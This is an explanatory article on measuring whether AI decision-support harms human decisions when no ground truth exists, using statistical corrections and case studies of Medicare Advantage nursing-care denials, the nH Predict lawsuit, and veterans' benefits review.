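# Detecting AI decision-support failures when no ground truth exists

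## What it means to detect a failure without knowing the right answer

Decision support is an AI output, such as a score, summary, recommendation or alert, that goes to a person who makes the final decision. A judge may receive a risk score before a bail hearing, and a doctor may see a suggested diagnosis next to a scan. The organisation that uses such a system is its deployer, and it is often not the organisation that built it. Deployers need to know whether the system is making decisions worse. In much of this work there is no ground truth, meaning an independent record of the right answer, so deployers cannot use the obvious method of checking a sample of decisions against it.

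Developers use the same term more loosely, for labels that may be only somebody's opinion. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains that ground truth in AI development means the labels in a data set, against which developers measure the system's accuracy.

### Accurate advice and better decisions

An AI's advice can be accurate without helping people make better decisions, and it can help them even when it is inaccurate.

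Good advice does not always improve decisions. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a large language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it.

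People who receive poor advice, however, can still make better decisions than the advice recommends. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand. A physician who always followed the AI's single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose one 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without any advice. This difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that weak advice helped. But when the recommendation was poor, many physicians adapted it by choosing slightly more or less fluid or blood-pressure medication, and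 the resulting treatment was usually better.

A deployer therefore cannot use a vendor's accuracy figure to establish whether an AI improves people's decisions. The best-known summary of the research, a meta-analysis of over 100 experiments by Malone and co-workers (2024), does not establish this either. It found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, but where the AI is the better of the two, people can fall short of it and still do better than they would alone. The relevant comparison is between people with the advice and people deciding alone, as in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), the statistical framework for a randomised trial of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin.

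Harmful influence is advice that leads a person to a worse decision than they would have made without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme for counting instances of this. The scheme covers cases where the person's first view and the advice differ and one of them is right.

| | Person changes the decision to follow the advice | Person leaves the decision unchanged |
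|---|---|---|
| **Advice wrong, first view right** | Harmful influence: a right decision becomes wrong | No harm: the person resists bad advice |
| **Advice right, first view wrong** | Helpful influence: a wrong decision becomes right | Missed benefit: the error stands, but the advice did not cause it |

Researchers also speak of over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. The underlying tendency is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them.

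A pathology experiment shows why the cells of the table need separate counts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it, so a deployer who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement. The advice may not have caused all 38 new errors, since experts do not always give the same answer when they see an image twice, and the experiment had no second unaided round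 to measure that.

Other experiments have found much larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures cover only cases with wrong advice, whereas the 38 errors in pathology are measured against all cases, so the gap between the two results is smaller than it appears.

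People who often overrule an AI are not necessarily catching its mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

All of these experiments had an answer key, and the pathology experiment also recorded what each expert thought before seeing the advice. A deployer usually has neither. The caseworker, for example, sees the score as soon as they open the file. Von Felten and colleagues point out that even with a recorded first view, nobody can infer the advice's influence when the two agree. The remaining option is to compare results across many cases, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) contrasts with case-by-case measures of reliance. This requires a comparison group of similar cases decided without the AI advice. Comparing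 easy cases decided with AI to hard cases decided without it would mislead. The sepsis system's recommendations, for instance, looked better than clinicians' past decisions across 6,928 patients, but that advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case.

### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Qualified people sometimes disagree about what is correct. Two managers may interview the same applicant and disagree about whether the applicant is a good candidate, with no further record to prove either of them right. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?*, followed managers at a large American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. Each tool had high reported accuracy against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in practice. When the managers looked for the cause, they found uncertainty in the expert labels themselves.

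In other work a right answer exists but comes late. A bank that grants a 25-year mortgage takes many years to find out whether the borrower will repay, and by then it may have replaced the AI model that recommended the loan. Deployers who cannot wait instead use a proxy outcome, an event they can measure sooner than the outcome that matters, such as a missed payment in the first year. But a borrower can miss one payment and still repay the whole loan.

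The decision can also hide the outcome. If the bank refuses the mortgage, it never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines which cases have visible outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives bail, lending and hiring as examples. Medicine has an older term, verification bias, for a closely related problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to 1983 work by Begg and Greenes on diagnostic tests whose results doctors confirm only in selected patients.

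More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. The bank's records show how often applicants repay among those a loan officer approved, but the bank wants to know how often all applicants would repay. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) writes the first quantity as P(Y | X, D = 1) and the second as P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome, X is what the records contain and D = 1 means that the human decision allowed the outcome to be seen. Matching each refused applicant to an approved one with the same income and credit history may not fill the gap, because the loan officer may have refused over something that came up in the interview and was never recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises this complication for judges. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that even a visible outcome is the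 outcome under only one of the possible decisions.

### Four noisy signals

Without ground truth, a deployer has to work with noisy signals, which are measurements that correlate with wrong decisions but miss some errors and raise some false alarms. Four such signals recur in practice.

- **Appeal reversals.** The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer or court changes. It covers only the people who appealed.
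- **Expert disagreement.** Independent specialists look at the same cases, and the deployer counts how often they would have decided differently. Formal models of expert error try to work out how much weight the specialists' verdicts deserve. They are needed because, as Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, show, a real expert scores little better than a coin toss on cases where experts split almost evenly.
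- **Counterfactual audits.** A tester changes the advice, or one detail of the case, and records whether the decision changes. This measures influence directly but leaves open whether the influence is harmful.
- **Outcome tracking.** The deployer follows decided cases to see what later happens, and so runs into both delay and selective labels.

Research on scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise AI work that the supervisor could not do or check without help, faces a similar difficulty.

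### From flags to errors

Some simple arithmetic governs any signal that sorts decisions into "looks wrong" and "looks fine". Two numbers describe the quality of such a check. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of wrong decisions that it catches. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of right decisions that it leaves unflagged. If a share e of all decisions is wrong, the check flags a share

q = e·Se + (1 − e)(1 − Sp).

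The first term is the errors that the check catches, and the second is its false alarms. The formula comes from epidemiology, where e is the share of people with a disease and the check is a blood test or a scan. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

If 5% of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a check with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 35 of the 50 wrong decisions and also flags 95 of the 950 right ones. It therefore flags 130 decisions, or 13% of the total, and only about 27% of those flags point to a real error. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general expression for this share, the positive predictive value, as e·Se/q, where e is the error rate, Se is the sensitivity and q is the proportion of decisions flagged. The share falls as errors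 become rarer. Von Felten and colleagues cite the standard example of mammograms with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result do.

The check would flag 10% of decisions even if all of them were right, so a flag rate of 13% does not mean that 13% of decisions are wrong.

A deployer who knows Se and Sp can run the formula backwards and recover the error rate:

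e = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. With the numbers above, it gives 0.03/0.60, or the correct 5%. However, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the true specificity were 87% instead of 90%, the same 13% flag rate would imply no errors at all, and at 93% it would imply an error rate of 9.5%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a real case in which a rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of a group of pregnant participants. The test's specificity had been estimated from only 32 uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

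Edwards and colleagues think the largest barrier to using the method may be that researchers lack good values for sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). Estimating them requires cases where the truth has been established by better means, and a deployer without ground truth has few of these. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on a commercial AI agent that caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of failure. Nobody had measured the check's specificity, so the paper presents its corrected failure rate, about three to six times the reported one, only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

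### Comparing decisions with and without AI

A deployer who wants to know only whether AI makes decisions worse can get by with less. The flag-rate formula rearranges to q = (Se + Sp − 1)·e + (1 − Sp). Write it once for cases decided with AI and once for the comparison group, subtract, and the false-alarm term (1 − Sp) cancels:

q(with AI) − q(without AI) = (Se + Sp − 1) × [e(with AI) − e(without AI)].

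*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the same relation for AI graders. The factor Se + Sp − 1 is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for one that flags right and wrong decisions at the same rate. For the check above, it is 0.6. Suppose AI raises the true error rate from 5% to 8%. The flag rate then rises from 13% to 14.8%, a difference of 1.8 points, which is 0.6 of the true 3-point difference. The measured gap is smaller than the true one but has the same direction, so a deployer who doesn't know Se and Sp can still use a fairly poor check to rank the two groups, as long as the check does better than chance.

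An imperfect check requires a larger sample. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions (80% power, 5% significance), telling 5% from 8% with a perfect check takes roughly 1,100 cases in each group. If an imperfect check makes those rates appear as 13% and 14.8%, telling them apart takes about 5,800 in each group. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* reports this kind of calculation for a clinical trial with 2,512 patients, in which software would measure the outcome from medical records. The smallest difference the trial could detect was 5.4 percentage points with error-free measurement. It was larger with sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, but still under 10 points, which is good enough for many purposes.

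All of this depends on the check having the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. Statisticians call misclassification non-differential when this condition holds and differential when it does not. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) sets out the distinction for the two arms of a drug trial. AI can easily break the condition, because a reviewer who reads the AI's fluent summary before the case file may overlook the same facts that the summary left out. Suppose this lowers the reviewer's sensitivity from 70% to 40% in the AI group and changes nothing else. With 8% of decisions wrong, the AI group's flag rate is 12.4%. The comparison group, with 5% wrong, still has a flag rate of 13%, so the check ranks the AI as the better option even though it has made decisions worse.

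Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two language models answered biology questions from a benchmark with a known answer key, and a third model graded their reasoning without seeing the key. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the grader scored it 12.7 points lower, with a confidence interval well away from zero. The grader had accepted about 99% of the weaker model's correct answers but only 75% of the stronger one's. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on the weaker model alone increased the apparent deficit to 33 points, and only comparison with the answer key revealed the mistake.

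The main protection is to keep reviewers from knowing which group a case belongs to. Epidemiologists learned this from interviewers who questioned subjects differently when they knew which ones had been exposed to a suspected hazard. The *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings* describes this bias in pesticide research. For a deployer, it means removing the AI's output from the file before a reviewer sees it. Where that is impossible, the deployer can settle a sample of cases from each group by a more expensive method and estimate sensitivity and specificity separately, as Edwards and colleagues advise when error rates may differ between groups. Appeals are harder to protect because the person deciding whether to appeal has already read the decision. If AI-drafted refusals are more persuasive than the ones staff used to write, fewer people will contest them,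 and reversals can fall while wrong refusals rise.

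## Denied nursing care in Medicare Advantage: reading an appeal reversal rate

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. More than half of its members get their cover through Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the government pays private insurers a fixed monthly amount for each member, however much care the member uses. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to refuse care. They control spending partly through prior authorisation, under which the insurer pays for a treatment only if the hospital or doctor got its approval beforehand.

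Some of these requests are for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients receive short-term nursing and therapy after leaving hospital. If the insurer denies the request, the patient or the provider can appeal, first to the insurer itself. Insurers reverse about 95% of the nursing denials that reach this stage. The data do not show that nearly all nursing denials are wrong. They also do not support treating a similar figure as the error rate of an AI tool, which is how it has become known in a lawsuit over that tool.

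### naviHealth, nH Predict and the lawsuit

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, reviews requests for nursing care through naviHealth, a company it bought in 2020. naviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in the facility and where they will go afterwards.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes the company's process. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, and only these physicians can issue a denial. Once a patient is in a facility, coordinators use nH Predict to plan the discharge and to help choose dates for checking whether the patient still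 qualifies. By the company's account, nH Predict supports the coordinators' decisions and plays no part in the physicians' denials.

Potter (2026) recounts the complaint in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The estate of Gene Lokken and others filed it in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to cut off coverage, knowing that patients won about 90% of their appeals and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The "90% error rate" quoted online is this share of successful appeals. Potter, a critic of the industry, adds that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projected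 days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

No court has ruled on whether nH Predict decides coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. In the surviving contract claims, the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A March ruling on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over left the tool's actual role for later (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the court extended a deadline for expert evidence and asked the parties to propose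 new dates for the rest (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). Even a final judgment may not settle whether the denials were medically right, since a company can break a promise about who decides and still reach the right decision.

### What the inspector general counted

The best figures on reversals come from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's internal watchdog. For HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), investigators collected every request for admission to a skilled nursing facility that 19 large insurers and their contractors processed in June 2024. These insurers cover 29.3 million people, or 86% of Medicare Advantage members. The news article *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates*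 (2026) gives the counts behind the percentages:

- The insurers received about 109,400 requests and denied about 13,500 of them, or 12%.
- Patients and providers appealed 2,445 of the denials, or 18%.
- The insurers overturned 2,313 of the appealed denials, or 95%.

Denial rates ranged from 0.4% at one insurer to 23% at another. Insurers denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11% of other requests.

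naviHealth handled half of all the requests, for UnitedHealth and for other insurers. It denied 14% of them, while insurers that used their own staff denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. On appeal, insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's denials. That is not much of a contrast with the overall 95%, because these percentages imply that naviHealth issued more than half of all the denials and so largely determined the average.

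UnitedHealth also raised the average. It received 42% of the appeals and granted 99.7% of them, refusing about three out of more than a thousand. The other 18 insurers together granted about 91% of theirs.

### From a reversal rate to a range

A deployer wants to know what share of all denials were wrong. Suppose for the moment that appeals always reach the right answer. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the reversal rate, and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong is then

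w = a·r + (1 − a)·u.

With the inspector general's figures, a is 0.18 and r is 0.95, so w = 0.17 + 0.82u. The share of denials that were wrong could be as low as 17%, if every unappealed denial was right (u = 0), or as high as 99%, if every unappealed denial was wrong (u = 1). The data are compatible with anything in between, because nobody appealed 82% of the denials.

The range narrows a little if we assume that people are at least as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a right one. Then u cannot be higher than r, so the upper limit falls from 99% to 95%, while the lower limit stays the same. The range is even wider for the figures in the lawsuit. If 0.2% of denials lead to an appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed, the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.2% to almost 100%.

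The lower limit of 17% depends on every reversal having corrected a mistake. If only half of them did, the limit falls to about 9%.

Reversals also reveal only mistaken denials. Nobody appeals an approval, so the figures leave out the 88% of requests that insurers granted, some of which may have been for facility stays that patients did not need. If an AI tool led staff to approve more unnecessary stays, the reversal rate would not show it.

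### Who appeals

Whether unappealed denials resemble appealed ones depends on why people appeal. A patient whose doctor thinks the denial is plainly wrong has more reason to contest it, which would make appealed denials wrong more often than the rest. A family that cannot pay for a stay also has more to gain from an appeal, but may have less help preparing one.

Illness and lack of knowledge can keep patients with strong cases from appealing. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* describes helpline callers who do not know how to begin an appeal or cannot wait for the result. Those who appealed a nursing denial waited around six days for a decision, and 17% of them waited ten days or more, often in a hospital bed. The sickest patients may have the strongest claim to nursing care but be the least able to appeal. Appealed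 cases could therefore be stronger or weaker than unappealed ones, so the assumption that lowers the upper limit to 95% is plausible but not certain.

Legal scholars faced a similar problem when they tried to learn about the law from verdicts. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes that reach trial are an unrepresentative sample. When both sides can see who would win, they settle to save the cost of a trial. The remaining disputes are close, and if both sides have about the same amount at stake, plaintiffs will win roughly half of them whether the law is generous to plaintiffs or harsh. One can therefore learn little about disputes in general from the win rate at trial.

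The reversal rate for nursing appeals is far from Priest and Klein's 50%, probably because a first appeal is more like a settlement negotiation than a trial. The insurer is reviewing its own decision and can give way in any case it does not want to defend to an outsider. But Priest and Klein's broader argument still applies, that a side's win rate depends on which disputes reach a decision as well as on who was right.

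KFF, a health policy research organisation, provides limited evidence on the unappealed cases in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which covers all services, from scans to surgery. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, but insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in every year. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the reversal rate should have dropped. It barely moved, which suggests that many people with good cases had not been appealing. This evidence is weak, however, because the kinds of requests that insurers denied may have changed over those five years.

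### Why insurers reverse their own decisions

An insurer may reverse a denial because it has received new information. If a hospital leaves out a therapist's notes and supplies them with the appeal, the first decision may have been reasonable given the file the insurer had. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's Payer Issues, reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, made this objection to the inspector general's findings. The delay is the same for the patient, but the reason for the reversal matters to a deployer because a better request form would address missing documents, while changing the AI or retraining the reviewers would do little.

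Alternatively, the insurer may reverse denials to avoid independent review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that losing there hurts the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes. An insurer that expects few appeals could therefore deny freely and concede to anyone who appeals. UnitedHealth's 99.7% reversal rate looks more like the result of such a policy than of case-by-case judgement, although careless first decisions would produce the same figure.

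Data that insurers published in 2026 allow a rough check of the idea that they concede appeals to avoid automatic independent review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers requests from 2025 under three kinds of insurance. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Unlike Medicare Advantage, the other two don't have automatic independent review, so the gap fits the idea. But automatic review can't be the whole explanation for UnitedHealth, which overturned 81% of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans. The other insurers in the Medicaid group overturned between 22% and 48%.

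The 67% covers only six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment, so comparing it with the 80.7% that KFF calculated for 2024 does not establish a fall. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals or break the results down by service. An insurer that reported overturning 0% of appeals did not have to state whether it had received any.

Denial rates are also hard to compare between insurers. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024 and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance received three times as many requests per member, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. If an insurer stops requiring approval for routine treatments, its denial rate will rise even if it decides the remaining cases as before.

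### Hospital stays that insurers would not concede

A second report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers requests from the same month and helps to test the explanations for the 95%. It looks at two services that cost more than nursing care. Long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions, often for more than 25 days. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. The table combines the reports with KFF's figures on appeals and gives the range for each service, calculated as before.

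| | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation facility | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a stay (traditional Medicare, 2023) | $16,000 | $24,000 | $43,000 |
| Share of requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Share of denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Share of appeals overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Possible share of denials that were wrong | 17–99% | 13–82% | 13–77% |
| Overturned denials per 100 requests | 2 | 7 | 8 |

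Insurers upheld their denials in almost two thirds of the long-term hospital appeals, even though all three services have the same automatic independent review and the same star ratings. The wish to avoid an outside reviewer is therefore not enough on its own to make insurers concede. It could still lead them to concede appeals over cheaper stays, because conceding a $16,000 stay costs much less than conceding a $43,000 one. Insurers may also have been right more often about long-term hospitals.

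A low reversal rate does not prove that an insurer's denials were correct, because an insurer that reads the coverage rules too strictly may make the same mistake on appeal. The inspector general suspected a problem of this kind because denial rates for long-term hospitals ranged from 8% at one insurer to 80% at CVS Health. Reversal rates varied just as widely. CVS reversed 10% of appealed denials for long-term hospitals but more than 80% of those for rehabilitation, while Humana reversed only 14% of its appealed rehabilitation denials. These differences, even within one company, suggest that a reversal rate depends as much on how an insurer handles appeals as on how well it made the first decision.

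The last row of the table reverses the ranking. Nursing facilities have by far the highest reversal rate, but a request for a long-term hospital was about four times as likely as a request for a nursing facility to end in a denial that the insurer later withdrew. A deployer trying to find where patients most often have to appeal to get care would pick the wrong service if it watched only the reversal rate.

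### Re-reading a random sample

HHS OIG had already avoided the selection problem in a study published in 2022. It drew a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed them. Reviewers checked the files against Medicare's coverage rules and found that 13% of the denied requests met those rules.

The 13% and the 95% differ mainly because the first is a share of all denials and the second is a share of appealed nursing denials. KFF's figures for 2019 show how both can be true. People appealed 7.5% of denials that year and won a little over 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 6% of all denials. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, reversals account for 6 of the 13 percentage points. The other 7 points are wrong denials that nobody appealed, or about 8% of unappealed denials. If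 no reversal corrected a real mistake, that share rises to about 14%. This calculation is rough because it combines two data sets and the 13% has a sampling error of around four points either way. Still, it puts the share of wrong decisions among unappealed denials far below the reversal rate of over 80%.

The two methods also apply different standards. Reviewers in the 2022 study asked whether each request met the rules, based on the evidence in the file. An appeal may succeed because new documents arrived later or because the insurer wanted to be done with the case, and neither reason would make the original denial an error in the study. But the reviewers also found that insurers had rejected some requests for lack of evidence when the records already in the file were sufficient.

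Mistakes of this kind can happen without AI. The same study included denied requests for payment for care that patients had already received, and 18% of those requests met the rules. Most of these errors happened because staff overlooked something, such as a document, or because claims systems were programmed incorrectly.

The 13% figure may not apply to nursing care in 2024, because the sample covered all kinds of services and came from five years earlier. The inspector general plans to examine a sample of case files on nursing and rehabilitation requests, which would supply a figure for that care. Any deployer could get an equivalent figure for its own system by randomly auditing cases that were not appealed.

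### What the figures leave open about nH Predict

The inspector general's reports and the lawsuit concern different decisions, though critics of UnitedHealth often cite them together. The reports cover requests for admission, whereas Lokken was already in rehabilitation when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying. According to UnitedHealth Group, care coordinators have not used nH Predict in prior authorisation since May 2023, more than a year before the requests that the inspector general studied. If that is true, the 14% denial rate and the 97% reversal rate are for decisions that naviHealth's staff made without the tool.

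naviHealth's record on hospital stays points the same way. It denied 73% of requests for long-term hospitals and 68% of those for rehabilitation facilities, more than either insurers' own staff or other contractors. UnitedHealth states that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for these services at all, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted this on the evidence before it. So naviHealth has higher denial rates than others even where the tool plays no part. Its instructions to staff could explain the difference, or its patients could have weaker claims.

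Some evidence connects automation with denials. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), in a letter to UnitedHealthcare, repeated its earlier finding that the company's denial rate for nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent bought naviHealth. In its 2024 report, the subcommittee also found that a UnitedHealthcare committee approved an "auto authorization model" after learning that it sped up reviews and increased denials. The approval is good evidence that managers knew automation could raise denials and went ahead, but it does not establish that the additional denials were wrong. The purchase of naviHealth brought in new staff and procedures as well as the tool, so comparing denial rates before and after the purchase cannot separate their effects.

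In the letter, the senators also compared denial rates before and after to argue that little had improved. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of nursing requests in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. The company says coordinators had nH Predict in 2022 but not in June 2024. The similar rates are weak evidence against a large effect on admissions, because staff may have kept habits they formed with the tool and the second figure covers only one month.

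The tool could have a larger effect on patients who are already in a facility, where coordinators still use it to help choose review dates. Coverage can end at each review. If a predicted stay of 14 days leads a coordinator to schedule a review a week earlier than they otherwise would, some patients may lose coverage a week earlier, even though a physician judges every case individually. The inspector general's figures don't include such decisions. Testing for the effect would require a comparison group of patients whose coordinators chose review dates without seeing a prediction.

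UnitedHealth's records may eventually help. The court ordered the company to hand over records from its internal AI Review Board and documents on its handling of nursing claims going back to January 2017, two and a half years before naviHealth began this work for it. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the company's most recent public review found minor problems in how UnitedHealthcare writes its medical policies but did not evaluate how the insurer applies them.

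Traditional Medicare is now trying out AI in prior authorisation. Its WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began on 1 January 2026 in six states and covers selected services, including skin substitutes for severe wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. Appeals alone will be a poor guide to how well WISeR works. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of traditional Medicare's denials and won 28.7% of those appeals. Success rates ranged from 22% for certain outpatient services to 64% for medical equipment.

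WISeR runs in only six states, so Medicare can compare them with the others, which the Medicare Advantage data don't allow. But WISeR introduces a new approval requirement and AI review at the same time, so a difference between states would reflect both. To measure the AI's effect separately, Medicare would have to assign some requests in the six states to reviewers who work without it.

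## Veterans' benefits and Robodebt: when internal review and the courts disagree

Re-reading a random sample of decisions avoids the bias of looking only at appealed ones, but the error rate still depends on what the reviewers count as an error. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' disability pay and other benefits, re-read random samples for years and reported that 91% to 95% of its decisions were free of error. Yet when veterans appealed the Board's decisions in court, the court sent most of them back. People made these decisions without AI, so the Board's record also suggests how much error and disagreement a deployer may find before it introduces any system.

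### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

A veteran who disagrees with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) about a benefit can appeal to the Board and then to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. A Board judge has to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical case has thousands of pages of exhibits.

In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme in which a team of staff attorneys checked a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions for legal errors. An attorney who found an error wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went to the veteran.

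Drafts were selected for review at random, so the unreviewed ones could serve as a comparison group. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used this group to test the review programme on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won.

One likely reason is that the attorneys flagged fewer than one draft in ten, so most of the reviewed drafts would have gone out unchanged even if judges had corrected every flagged one. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board reported the share of error-free drafts to Congress as its accuracy rate, so each error an attorney found made the Board look worse.

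Two of the researchers compare the attorneys' reviews with the court's rulings in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR). When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court reversed or returned three quarters of them. Selection into appeal may explain part of the gap, as it did for nursing denials. It can't explain all of it, because on the same decisions the attorneys found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did.

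### What the Board and the court count as an error

The Board's attorneys and the court apply different standards. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from Congress's audit office, explains that the attorneys count only "undebatable" errors because they must respect the judge's discretion. The court also considers whether the Board adequately explained its findings, and about three quarters of its reasons for returning cases are inadequate explanations.

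Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a veteran's back injury dates from military service, and the judge accepts the opinion that it does not but gives no reason. An attorney reviewing the decision may find no undebatable error, since a reasonable judge could believe either doctor. The court may still send the decision back because the veteran cannot tell why the claim failed. The judge can then deny the claim again and explain why.

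The Board objects that the court has broad licence to return cases because the law does not define an adequate explanation, and that the court rarely reverses a decision outright. Many cases also go back after mediation, without a judge examining them. Court officials told GAO that when VA agrees to take a case back, it is generally acknowledging a mistake or a need for more information. Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery*, are closer to the Board's view, arguing that most of the court's output is wasted effort. Ames, who used to run the Board's quality review office, also co-wrote the study that found the office's work ineffective, so he has criticised both measures.

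In the 2022 financial year, attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the Board's newer appeals process, which gave the Board an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Over the four years to 2022, the court returned more than 80% of appealed cases at least in part. Both figures can be correct, but neither gives the share of veterans whom the Board wrongly refused.

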